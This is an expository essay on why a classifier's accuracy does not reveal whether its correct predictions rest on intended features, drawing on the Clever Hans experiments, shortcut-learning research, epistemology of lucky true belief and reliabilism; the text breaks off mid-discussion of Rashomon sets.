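# When a correct prediction is not a reliable one: accuracy and what a classifier has learned

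## Correct answers and what they can rest on

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of several categories. It might identify the kind of animal in a photograph, or sort email into spam and ordinary mail. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test cases in which it gives the right category. Accuracy does not show how the program reached its answers. For example, a program can label photographs of cows correctly by detecting the grass, and it will then tend to fail on a cow on a beach. Psychologists encountered this problem in animals before anyone had built a classifier, and their best-known case involved a horse.

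### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Mr. von Osten exhibited his horse Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, read, spell, count, know the calendar and recognise musical tones. He also answered strangers while his owner was away. A commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks that September and found none. Several reputable scientists said publicly that the horse could think.

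Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, settled the matter with experiments he reported in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). Using the same kinds of question, he compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the correct answer with its answers when the questioner did not. He alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or confusion could not explain the horse's failures. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum when they both knew the total.

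| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 right | 0 of 12 right |

Pfungst reported that Hans, the horse, answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% otherwise. Hans did better on calendar questions, giving the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner didn't know, but his keeper was standing by and knew the weekdays of those dates. Hans failed on more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out.

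These trials showed that the horse depended on something in the people around him, but not what it was. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the right number came, which stopped it. Hans answered wrongly when Pfungst suppressed these movements, and Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making them on purpose.

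Ordinary performances could not have revealed this, however many sums were correct. The questioner normally knew the answer, so the head movement coincided with the right number. Pfungst had to think of a possible source for the cue and then run trials without it.

### What accuracy measures

A developer who wants a classifier starts from a collection of examples. Each consists of an input and a label, the category that somebody has recorded for it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out the standard account. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label, and its accuracy is the probability that f(x) equals the recorded label y for a new example from the same source. Nobody can observe that probability directly. Developers therefore split the examples at random, use one part to train the classifier, keep the other part back as a test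 set, and count the matches:

accuracy on the test set = (number of test items for which f(x) = y) / (number of test items)

Accuracy measured on a test set is a trustworthy estimate only if the developers never consult that set while choosing the classifier. The estimate becomes more precise as the number of test items grows. With 1,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 90%, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. A million images would cut the margin to less than a tenth of a point, but the accuracy would still not show what the classifier based its answers on, because it measures only how often the predicted labels match the correct ones.

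A feature is any property of the input that can be relevant to the label, such as a shape, a colour, a word or part of the background. The intended features are those the designers meant the classifier to recognise, like the animal in an animal photograph. An unintended cue is any other property that correlates with the label in the data. When the data are split at random into training and test sets, such cues appear in both. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so do the cows in the test photographs. A same-source test, whose items come from the same source as the training data, therefore leaves the cue available, as Hans's exhibitions did when the questioner knew the answer.

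### Shortcuts

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use, and they list the "Clever Hans effect" among several older names for shortcut learning. They sort decision rules by which data the rules work on. Many possible rules do not fit the training data. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new examples but fails on data that differ from them systematically. The intended rule works on all of these data.

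In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, so it had been using position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Position, size and shape all fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in those pictures indicated which rule the designers intended.

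Geirhos and colleagues accept that the observer chooses the intended rule, although people often have firm expectations about it. Under their definition, a rule must also fail somewhere to count as a shortcut. "Unintended cue" is a slightly wider term because it concerns what an answer rests on. If a classifier relied on a background that accompanied the label wherever anyone used it, the background would be an unintended cue, but no drop in accuracy would ever reveal it.

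### Four combinations of label and basis

A classifier's label can be right or wrong, and the basis for it can be intended or unintended. Each of the four combinations suggests something different about the model or the data.

| | Rests on intended features | Rests on an unintended cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | No fault visible on this item | The data contain a cue that goes with the label, and accuracy counts the item as a success |
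| **Label wrong** | Too few training examples to separate similar categories, or a mistake in the recorded label | The cue and the label have come apart on this item, or the model extracts too little of what matters |

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, 750 based on the animal and 150 based on the background. Its accuracy is 90%, but it labels only 75% of the images correctly based on the animal, as intended. One in six of its correct answers depends on the background, and its accuracy would still be 90% if all 900 were based on the animal.

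How far the classifier's accuracy fell in a new place would depend on the backgrounds there. If they always pointed to the wrong animal, all 150 answers would become errors and accuracy would fall to 75%. If the backgrounds had no connection with the animal, and there were only two equally common animals to choose from, about half of the 150 would still be right by luck and accuracy would fall to about 82.5%. Both figures assume that the other 850 answers stay the same.

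Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, already diagnose faults by comparing a classifier's label with the features behind it. For each image, they listed an image classifier's most active internal features, described them in words such as "animal legs" or "furs", and paid online workers to judge whether the descriptions fitted the image and whether they fitted the label. In one error, the classifier mistook one breed of black dog for another, based on features that suited both. The researchers read a wrong label with correct features as a sign of too little training data. If the features fit the image and the label fits the features, yet the answer counts as wrong, they suspect the recorded label. Features that do not match the image point to a weakness in the part of the network that extracts them. If the features match the image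 but the label does not follow from them, the weakness is in the part that chooses the label.

Some of their correct predictions were hard to read this way. The classifier gave one image the label "baseball" with a probability of 1.0, but the workers had trouble connecting the listed features with baseball. For a cassette player, the wording was probably at fault, because the features annotated as "rubber tires" may have represented the two round speakers. A poor description alone can make the basis of a prediction look unintended.

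In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) report counts for all four combinations of right or wrong predictions and reasonable or unreasonable evidence. Their network labelled people in photographs as men or women, and a heat map showed which parts of each picture most influenced the label. Three people reviewed the maps for 750 test images. They accepted a map as reasonable only if the highlighted area contained enough to tell whether the person was a man or a woman and nothing irrelevant, such as a bicycle. Of the 750 predictions, 306 were right with a reasonable map, 310 were right with an unreasonable one, 33 were wrong with a reasonable map, and 101 were wrong with an unreasonable one. Accuracy was 82%, and 41% of all predictions were right with a reasonable map.

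Gao and colleagues also tuned a version of the network on 295 maps that an annotator had corrected by hand. Its accuracy was less than one point higher, at 83%, while the right-and-reasonable share rose 28 points to 69%. The exact shares depend on a strict standard, under which a single irrelevant object failed a map, and on heat maps, which show only imperfectly what a network used.

Most predictions draw on several features at once, so classifying their basis as either right or wrong is a simplification. Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025), in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, use fractions instead. For example, an image of a cat might be annotated with three reasons for its label (large round eyes, a furry body and a triangular face). If the model labels the image correctly and selects two of those reasons, it scores two-thirds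 under "right category, right reasons" and one-third under "right category, wrong reasons". The score records which reasons the model selects but does not show that the label depended on them.

### Senses of "reliable"

From here on, a reliable prediction means a correct prediction that rests mainly on the intended features. Grote and colleagues recognise this sense when they call a model unreliable for relying on the wrong features, and Tian and colleagues apply it to photographs by asking whether a label rests on the object. The word has at least four other meanings in the literature, and a classifier can be reliable in any of those senses while relying on an unintended cue.

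Many philosophers call a process reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true, as in Alvin Goldman's theory of justified belief. A classifier's truth ratio is the share of its outputs that are correct, which on a test set is its accuracy. Hans had a truth ratio above 90% when his questioner knew the answer.

Engineers often use "reliable" to mean that a system gives the same result when run again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this consistency and lists it beside robustness, predictability and safety, which concerns the severity of failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise separates repeated outcomes from whether confidence matches correctness. Repeating a test cannot reveal that a system relies on a cue that stays the same. The star-and-moon network would apply its position rule to the same picture in the same way every time. Pfungst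 had Hans repeat each answer in the placard test, and the answers were all correct when the questioner knew them.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. An animal classifier that looks only at the background can still be perfectly calibrated. If the background indicates the right animal in 95% of images and the classifier reports 95% confidence on every image, its accuracy is also 95% and its calibration error is zero.

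Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, tested five language models for reliance on shortcuts in eight text-classification tasks. They flagged a prediction as relying on a shortcut when the words that influenced it most were among the 5% of words most closely associated with its label in the data. On a task of sorting news by topic, all five models had a calibration error of only 0.01, and the test flagged between 92% and 97% of their predictions. Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

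Their figures support that trend unevenly. BERT had the most flagged predictions on two tasks. It had the lowest calibration error on one, judging whether sentences are grammatical, but by far the highest of the five models on the other, classifying questions. The criterion for flagging is also broad, since it counts "awesome" as a shortcut to the label "positive", though most designers would want a model to use that word. The arithmetic of the background example is therefore a stronger reason than this trend not to treat calibration as evidence of an intended basis.

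Reliability can also mean a score for a single prediction that indicates whether its label is probably right, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compare two ways of computing such a score. Uncertainty quantification estimates how unsure the model is or ought to be. Robustness quantification measures how far the model's learned probabilities could shift before the predicted label changed. Detavernier and De Bock test a score by discarding the lowest-scoring predictions first and tracking the accuracy of the rest. A perfect score would remove every wrong label before any right one, so it would favor keeping a right label even if the classifier got it from the background.

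*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (Hariharan, Xu and Yan, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to accept an image's label by retrieving the most similar pictures from about 130,000 others and checking how strongly they support it. On 5,000 test images, this raised accuracy among accepted answers from 85.84% to 88.88%, with 89.04% of the images accepted. The gain measures only whether the labels are correct, and pictures with a similar background can support a label as strongly as pictures of the same object.

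## What the theory of knowledge says about being right by luck

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has long dealt with people who are right for a poor reason. Someone who guesses the winner of a horse race may have a true belief, but she does not know who will win. A common explanation was that she has no good reason for her belief, so many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. That definition still counts some lucky beliefs as knowledge. Attempts to repair it have produced several precise conditions that a belief, or a classifier's label, can meet or fail.

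### Cases of lucky truth

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and is justified in believing whatever she correctly deduces from a justified belief. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them. He has good reasons for his conclusion, but it is true by luck, because his reasons are about Jones.

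In the other example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford but has no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Again Smith has reasoned from a false belief to a true one.

Bertrand Russell had published a simpler case in his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. As retold in Cambridge University Press' *Knowing what knowing is* (2018), a person walks past a wall clock, sees that it reads 9:12, and believes that is the time. She is right, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Looking at a clock is normally a good way to learn the time, so her belief seems justified as well as true.

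In a third kind of case, the instrument works properly. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described Henry, who drives through the countryside and names what he sees for his son. With excellent eyesight and a clear view, he points to a barn and says that it is a barn. Unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like real barns from the road. He has not met one yet, but he would have taken any of them for a barn. Goldman expected most people to say that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, and then to withdraw the claim when they hear about the façades. Neither Henry's justification nor the cause of his belief explains the change, because his evidence is the same with or without the façades, and a real barn causes his belief in both cases.

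In the Blue Bus case, a bus has caused a crash, and the evidence about who owns it is purely statistical. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city, and nothing else is known. If all companies' buses crash equally often, a court that always blamed Blue Bus would be right about four times in five. Yet Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that this evidence is not enough to punish the company, or even to stop looking for witnesses, because the figure has no direct connection with this particular crash.

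### What a lucky belief lacks

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman set out to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. His influential answer, now known as process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often produce false beliefs.

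Process reliabilism is plausible as an account of justification in the clock and barn cases. Reading clocks and recognising barns by sight both usually produce true beliefs, so the passer-by and Henry are both justified in what they believe. The theory does less well as an account of knowledge. In its simplest form, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets it out, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. Both the passer-by and Henry would then have knowledge.

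In his 1976 article, Goldman had used "reliable" in a more demanding sense. A reliable process must also produce true beliefs, or at least inhibit false ones, in relevant situations that did not occur. A person knows something only if she can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant alternative in which her belief would be false. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but her identical twin, Trudy, might well have been there instead. If Sam would have taken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that he is looking at Judy. Henry lacks knowledge for the same reason, because he cannot tell a barn from a façade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this local reliability, which concerns scenarios linked to the one at hand, whereas global reliability concerns a process across all or many of its uses.

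It is difficult to decide which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asked whether a façade would still be a relevant alternative if all the façades stood in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. He suspected that no rule settles such questions, but left the matter open.

Robert Nozick's 1981 account replaces the list of alternatives with one test, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. If the time had not been 9:12, the stopped clock would still have read 9:12 and the passer-by would still have believed it, so her belief is not sensitive. If the object beside the road had not been a barn, it might well have been a façade, and Henry would still have believed it was a barn, so his belief is not sensitive either.

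Sensitivity can demand too much, because the nearest situation in which a belief is false may be very remote. Most people believe that no powerful demon is deceiving them about everything. If a demon were doing so, they would believe the same thing, so the belief is insensitive however far-fetched the demon is. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have each defended a condition that ignores remote possibilities. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Philosophers often state this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been:

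a belief is safe in world w if it is true in every world w′ where the person still holds it and d(w, w′) < ε

Here d measures how different two worlds are, and ε sets how different a world can be and still count as nearby. The belief that it is 9:12 is unsafe, since the passer-by could easily have looked a minute later and formed the same belief. Henry could easily have been looking at a façade, so his belief is also unsafe. The belief about the demon can be safe if a world with such a demon is far away.

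A later variant of the clock case shows that a belief can meet both conditions and still be true by luck. A man naps every afternoon between four and five. Without his knowledge, his clock runs steadily backwards during that hour, from five to four. He wakes at exactly 4:30, the only moment when the clock is right, and believes that it is 4:30. At any other moment in the hour, the clock would have shown a different time, so he could not have falsely believed that it was 4:30. His belief is therefore both sensitive and safe, but it is true only because of when he woke. The safety condition can be widened to cover every belief he might easily have formed by the same method. He fails this wider test because a minute earlier he would have believed that it was 4:31. For a classifier, the wider test would cover the other labels it gives in nearby cases as well as repetitions of the same label.

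Sosa later approached the problem by asking why a belief is true. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compared believing with shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. If a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Likewise, the passer-by reads the stopped clock competently and gets the time right, but her competent reading led to the truth only by coincidence.

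Sosa's account and the safety condition differ on the barn case. Henry recognises a real barn through properly working eyesight, so his belief is apt even though he could easily have been wrong. Sosa accepts that Henry has knowledge of a basic kind, but philosophers who require safety deny it. They disagree about whether a judgment made in the right way can fail to be knowledge because it could easily have been wrong. The question also matters for classifiers, because a model can recognise an object by the intended features in a place full of convincing imitations.

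### From accurate models to knowledge

Vandenburgh applies these ideas to machine learning, in which computers learn rules from examples. He takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as enough for belief. If a model is right more than 90% of the time where people use it, reliabilism implies that they are justified in believing its outputs. Vandenburgh accepts this, but he thinks knowledge also requires being right for the right reason and being robust to error. He also holds that people should believe or act on something without further inquiry only if they know it. He concludes that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

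Vandenburgh's main example is a set of models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied partly on features such as the space above the patient's shoulders. He compares such a model with the stopped clock, but notes that reading clocks is a sound practice and the passer-by is unlucky to find a broken one, whereas the X-ray model's method itself depends on luck. He therefore finds the Blue Bus case a closer match for at least some models, which may rely on what is common in the data without much connection to the individual patient. In an extreme case, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate, although its answers don't depend on anyone's health.

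The argument is strongest on the difference between justified belief and knowledge. Its premise about action is easier to reject. Doctors often begin treatment on a reasonable suspicion, before they know the diagnosis, especially when waiting would be dangerous. Someone who thinks a high probability can be enough for action may agree with Vandenburgh about what accurate models fail to provide and still deny that trust requires it.

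Vandenburgh interprets safety for models to mean that a correct output is safe only if the model would also be correct in nearby situations where it gives the same output. Suppose a model correctly labels a gull photographed against water. If it would also label a warbler as a gull against the same water, its correct label is unsafe. The model could still be highly accurate in practice, because gulls usually appear near water.

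Vandenburgh does not require a model to withstand every possible trick. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at zebras even though someone could paint mules to look like them. Similarly, an attacker may be able to make a model fail by changing a single pixel in an image, but that possibility undermines knowledge only where such attacks are likely enough to count as nearby.

### Right features without safety, and safety without right features

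"Uses the right features" and "could not easily have been wrong" are different conditions, as a small example from Vandenburgh shows. They are easy to confuse because a model that relies on a background often fails when the background changes. In the example, a model must say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives a second number, y, which is 0 or 1 and has no bearing on the task. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers that x is 1 exactly when z is greater than 0.5.

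| x | y | z | Model's answer for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The model is right on all four possible inputs, so its answers are safe. But its calculation also uses y, and when both numbers are 1, the term containing y supplies 0.3 of the total of 1.3, or about 23%. An explanation of that answer could reasonably list y as a factor, and a developer might take this as a sign of a shortcut. Vandenburgh concludes that such an explanation is evidence of a fault, but that further facts can overturn this evidence.

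The example separates the conditions only partly. Changing y never changes the answer, so the model's predictions, which rest mainly on x, are still reliable. In a more extreme case, every cow in a country wears a yellow ear tag, no other animal does, and the tags never come off. A classifier that looks only for yellow tags will label every cow correctly. If nothing could easily disturb this arrangement, the labels are safe even under the wider test, although they rest entirely on an unintended cue.

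Henry's barn is the reverse case. He recognises it by the right features, those of a barn, but his belief is unsafe because of the fake barns elsewhere in the district. Vandenburgh describes a medical parallel, a COVID-19 detector that is accurate on healthy and infected patients but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Its diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even the correct ones are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. This holds even if the detector uses only signs of disease in the lungs.

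Evidence for one condition therefore does not establish the other. A developer has to find out what the classifier responds to in order to know whether a label is based on the animal. Judging whether the label is safe requires knowing which confusing cases could easily occur where people will use the classifier, and how it labels them. Removing the ear tag from a photograph would immediately show that the tag-reading classifier relies on the tag, but it would reveal an error only in a situation that, by assumption, hardly ever arises.

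### The case for trusting a tested process

Vandenburgh's opponents reply that people rely on many methods they cannot inspect. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) develops the most detailed version of this view, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. A simulation can be opaque because it takes so many steps that nobody could access and check them all in a lifetime. If justification required such a check, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek therefore place the grounds for trust outside the program. On their view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time.

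They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real system.
- Robustness analysis looks for a result that appears in many different models. In one study of epidemics in Italy, researchers compared a model of individual people with a model of travel between populations.
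- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations indicates which techniques have worked before.
- Expert knowledge also counts, although Durán and Formanek consider it weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

These sources need support of their own. A simulation that depends on random numbers is untrustworthy if its random-number generator is faulty, even if the rest of the work is careful. Durán and Formanek therefore require researchers to give reasons to think their checks are reliable, but acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

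In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups. Technical performance includes accuracy and low error rates. Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. Social scrutiny includes debate, replication and further testing by the relevant community. Durán illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system used established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems, and the debate clarified when doctors could rely on the finding.

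Durán also argues against looking inside a model for justification. The functions inside the model produced the output, so citing them to support it is circular. This argument works against someone who merely repeats how the model calculated its answer, but is less effective against someone who compares the features behind the answer with independent knowledge of the task. For example, a radiologist who objects to a model's use of the space above the shoulders relies on knowledge of lung disease that did not come from the model.

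For Durán, accuracy alone does not make a classifier reliable. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how often a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. To check that the network had not just memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still calls the classifier unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in the study of crime supports reading it from a face.

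The random-label test could not have answered that objection. Random labels break any link between the label and the photograph, whether the link comes from facial features or from how somebody took the pictures. A network that relied on differences between two sources of photographs would have passed the same test. Durán's objection is also partly about the basis for the labels, although he reaches it through background science. In this example, computational reliabilism and the demand for intended features lead to the same conclusion.

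Later work on the view likewise treats past accuracy as one kind of evidence among several. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) consider people who make predictions with the help of an AI system. Such a team achieves complementarity when it makes smaller errors than either the person or the system alone. They count past complementarity as evidence that the team is reliable. But they caution that measuring it requires knowing the right answers afterwards, and that a team can achieve complementarity while performing badly if the person and the system each perform worse alone.

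Alex London defended the role of accuracy in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they use lithium for mood disorders although they are still uncertain how it works. Plausible explanations have also supported treatments that did not work. London concludes that carefully testing a system's accuracy for a particular use can matter more than explaining how it reaches its answers.

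This is a serious argument against demanding an explanation in every case. But the comparison with drugs supports a particular kind of testing. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so other differences between the groups tend to balance out. A same-source test of a classifier has no such step, so the classifier can still use any unintended cue in the training data. If a hospital instead tests the classifier on its own patients, under conditions close enough to later use, the measured accuracy can justify relying on it there even if nobody knows which features it used. The hospital would still have to notice when its scanners, patients or procedures changed.

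Grote and colleagues raise a different difficulty for computational reliabilism. Past implementations and expert approval are useful evidence in a field with settled standards, but machine learning is often used in fields where experts disagree about how to use it. They disagree, for example, about how far judges should rely on computer estimates of risk. Where standards are disputed, Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism presupposes the understanding of models that it is supposed to supply.

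### Which cases the truth ratio covers

Any view that rests on a truth ratio must say which cases the ratio covers. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that process reliabilism has no good way to do this. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and believes that there is a maple tree nearby. The events that led to her belief happened only once, so they have no truth ratio. But they belong to many types of process, including forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, and judging a tree's species through a solid obstruction. The last type applies because the window is solid, although most solid obstructions would hide the tree. These types have very different truth ratios.

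The stopped clock shows how large the differences can be. Reading wall clocks usually gives the right time. Reading this clock, which stopped yesterday, gives the right minute for 2 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, a truth ratio of about 0.14%. Reading it at 9:12 always gives the right time.

Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a program tells cows from camels only by whether it detects grass or sand. In a test of 1,000 photographs, 900 show the animal in its usual surroundings and 100 show it in the other animal's. The program is 90% accurate. When it correctly labels a cow in a meadow, the relevant figure could be its 90% accuracy on the whole test or its 100% accuracy on cows on grass. In a zoo that keeps equal numbers of both animals on sand, its accuracy would be 50%, because it would call every animal a camel. All three figures are correct, but none of them alone determines whether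 a user should trust the label.

Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the type that gives sensible verdicts and does not implicitly rely on another standard of justification. They find no such rule in common sense, science or context. For example, a type that includes all judgments about species would assign the same reliability to identifying a giraffe as to identifying an alligator, which most people easily confuse with a crocodile. Dutant and Olsson (2013) argue in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that a statistical rule does not help either. They prove that it either gives no definite answer or counts a belief as reliable exactly when it is true. The second result is easy to see when a type contains a single case, because its truth ratio must be 100% or zero.

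Computational reliabilists can reply that engineers specify the type in practice by stating the task and setting. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, which matched local doctors' best judgments in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. This suggests that success in one country was weak evidence of success in another, although disagreement with doctors does not prove that the system was wrong. Grote and colleagues describe a related proposal, which judges reliability only over circumstances similar to the actual input. The range must be wide enough that a correct output is not an accident, and someone must still decide what makes two inputs similar.

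Applying the safety condition requires a similar decision about which worlds are nearby. Vandenburgh shows that the distance between two images is a poor measure of how close the worlds are. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, many pixels in the X-ray would be different, but almost nothing else would. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the image would be identical but the world would be very different. He suggests instead that a possibility is nearby if it is probable enough given the model's output.

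Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients whom the detector labels as having COVID-19 has SARS instead, and that any possibility with a probability above 5% counts as nearby. If the detector makes no other mistakes, its diagnoses are safe. During a SARS outbreak the figure might rise to 300 in 1,000, which would make all the diagnoses unsafe. Defining "nearby" by probability makes safety measurable, but it also makes safety similar to a truth ratio, the share of patients with this label in this hospital for whom the label is right. It would also make the Blue Bus verdict depend on the company's size. If Blue Bus ran 99.9% of the city's buses, the belief that it caused the crash would count as safe, although the evidence would still be purely statistical.

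It is more practical to state the choice openly. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the stability of one thing under changes to another, within a stated range and up to a stated tolerance. For the COVID-19 detector, a hospital could specify that accuracy must not fall by more than two percentage points when the share of SARS patients rises from 0 to 5%. A test could show whether the detector meets that requirement, whereas just calling the detector "robust" leaves open which changes it can withstand.

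## Why equal accuracy can hide different features

A developer who has decided which changes a classifier must withstand still has to choose a classifier, usually by its accuracy on a same-source test. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on such a test while responding to different features of the input. This follows from simple arithmetic, and a larger test does not prevent it.

### Two rules with the same score

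Accuracy is calculated only from the classifier's outputs and the recorded labels, so it doesn't measure what produced those outputs. If two classifiers give the same label to every test item, they have the same accuracy, even if one responds to the animal and the other to the ground under it. They can also have the same accuracy while giving different labels, as long as they make the same number of mistakes.

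In the earlier task of telling cows from camels, with the two equally common, one rule could always give the label that the animal's shape suggests, and another the label that the ground suggests. Each rule's accuracy is the probability that its label matches the recorded one. The shape rule can make mistakes because some photographs are blurred, so both rules might score 90%. In a zoo where the ground matches the animal only half the time, the ground rule again falls to 50%, but the shape rule stays at 90%.

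The test photographs can distinguish the rules only where exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent given the label, the share of such photographs is:

s(1 − c) + c(1 − s)

| s and c | Accuracy of each rule | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At an accuracy of 0.99, the rules differ on about 198 of 10,000 photographs. The shape rule is right on about 99 of these and the ground rule on the other 99, so their accuracy is about the same. Testing on more photographs would only show this more precisely.

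A developer who has recorded the ground in each photograph can compare the two rules on the photographs where the ground suggests the wrong animal, about 100 of the 10,000. The shape rule labels about 99 of these correctly, and the ground rule labels none correctly. A test of 1,000 photographs would contain only about ten such cases, and if c is 1, a test of any size would contain none. The independence assumption also matters, because if fog hides the animal and the ground in the same photographs, the two rules may fail together and never differ, even at 90% accuracy.

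The cue can also be the better predictor. If c is 0.95 and s is 0.9, a developer who selects for accuracy will select the ground rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their example is the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious patches of skin. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate program would have to use them. But the marks would be missing if the program saw the patient first. A tie is a different problem, because a model that uses the intended features would score just as well, and the test gives no reason to prefer it.

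### Sets of equally accurate models

Real training data usually allow far more than two good rules. Statisticians call a collection of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the set using a loss, a number that measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a classifier, the loss can be the share of wrong labels. The set contains every model of a chosen type whose expected loss exceeds a reference model's by at most ε, a tolerance the analyst picks.

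To measure how much one model depends on one feature, Fisher and colleagues scramble the feature. They give each item the feature value of some other item, which breaks its link with the label but keeps its values as common as before. Model reliance is then a ratio:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (ordinary expected loss)

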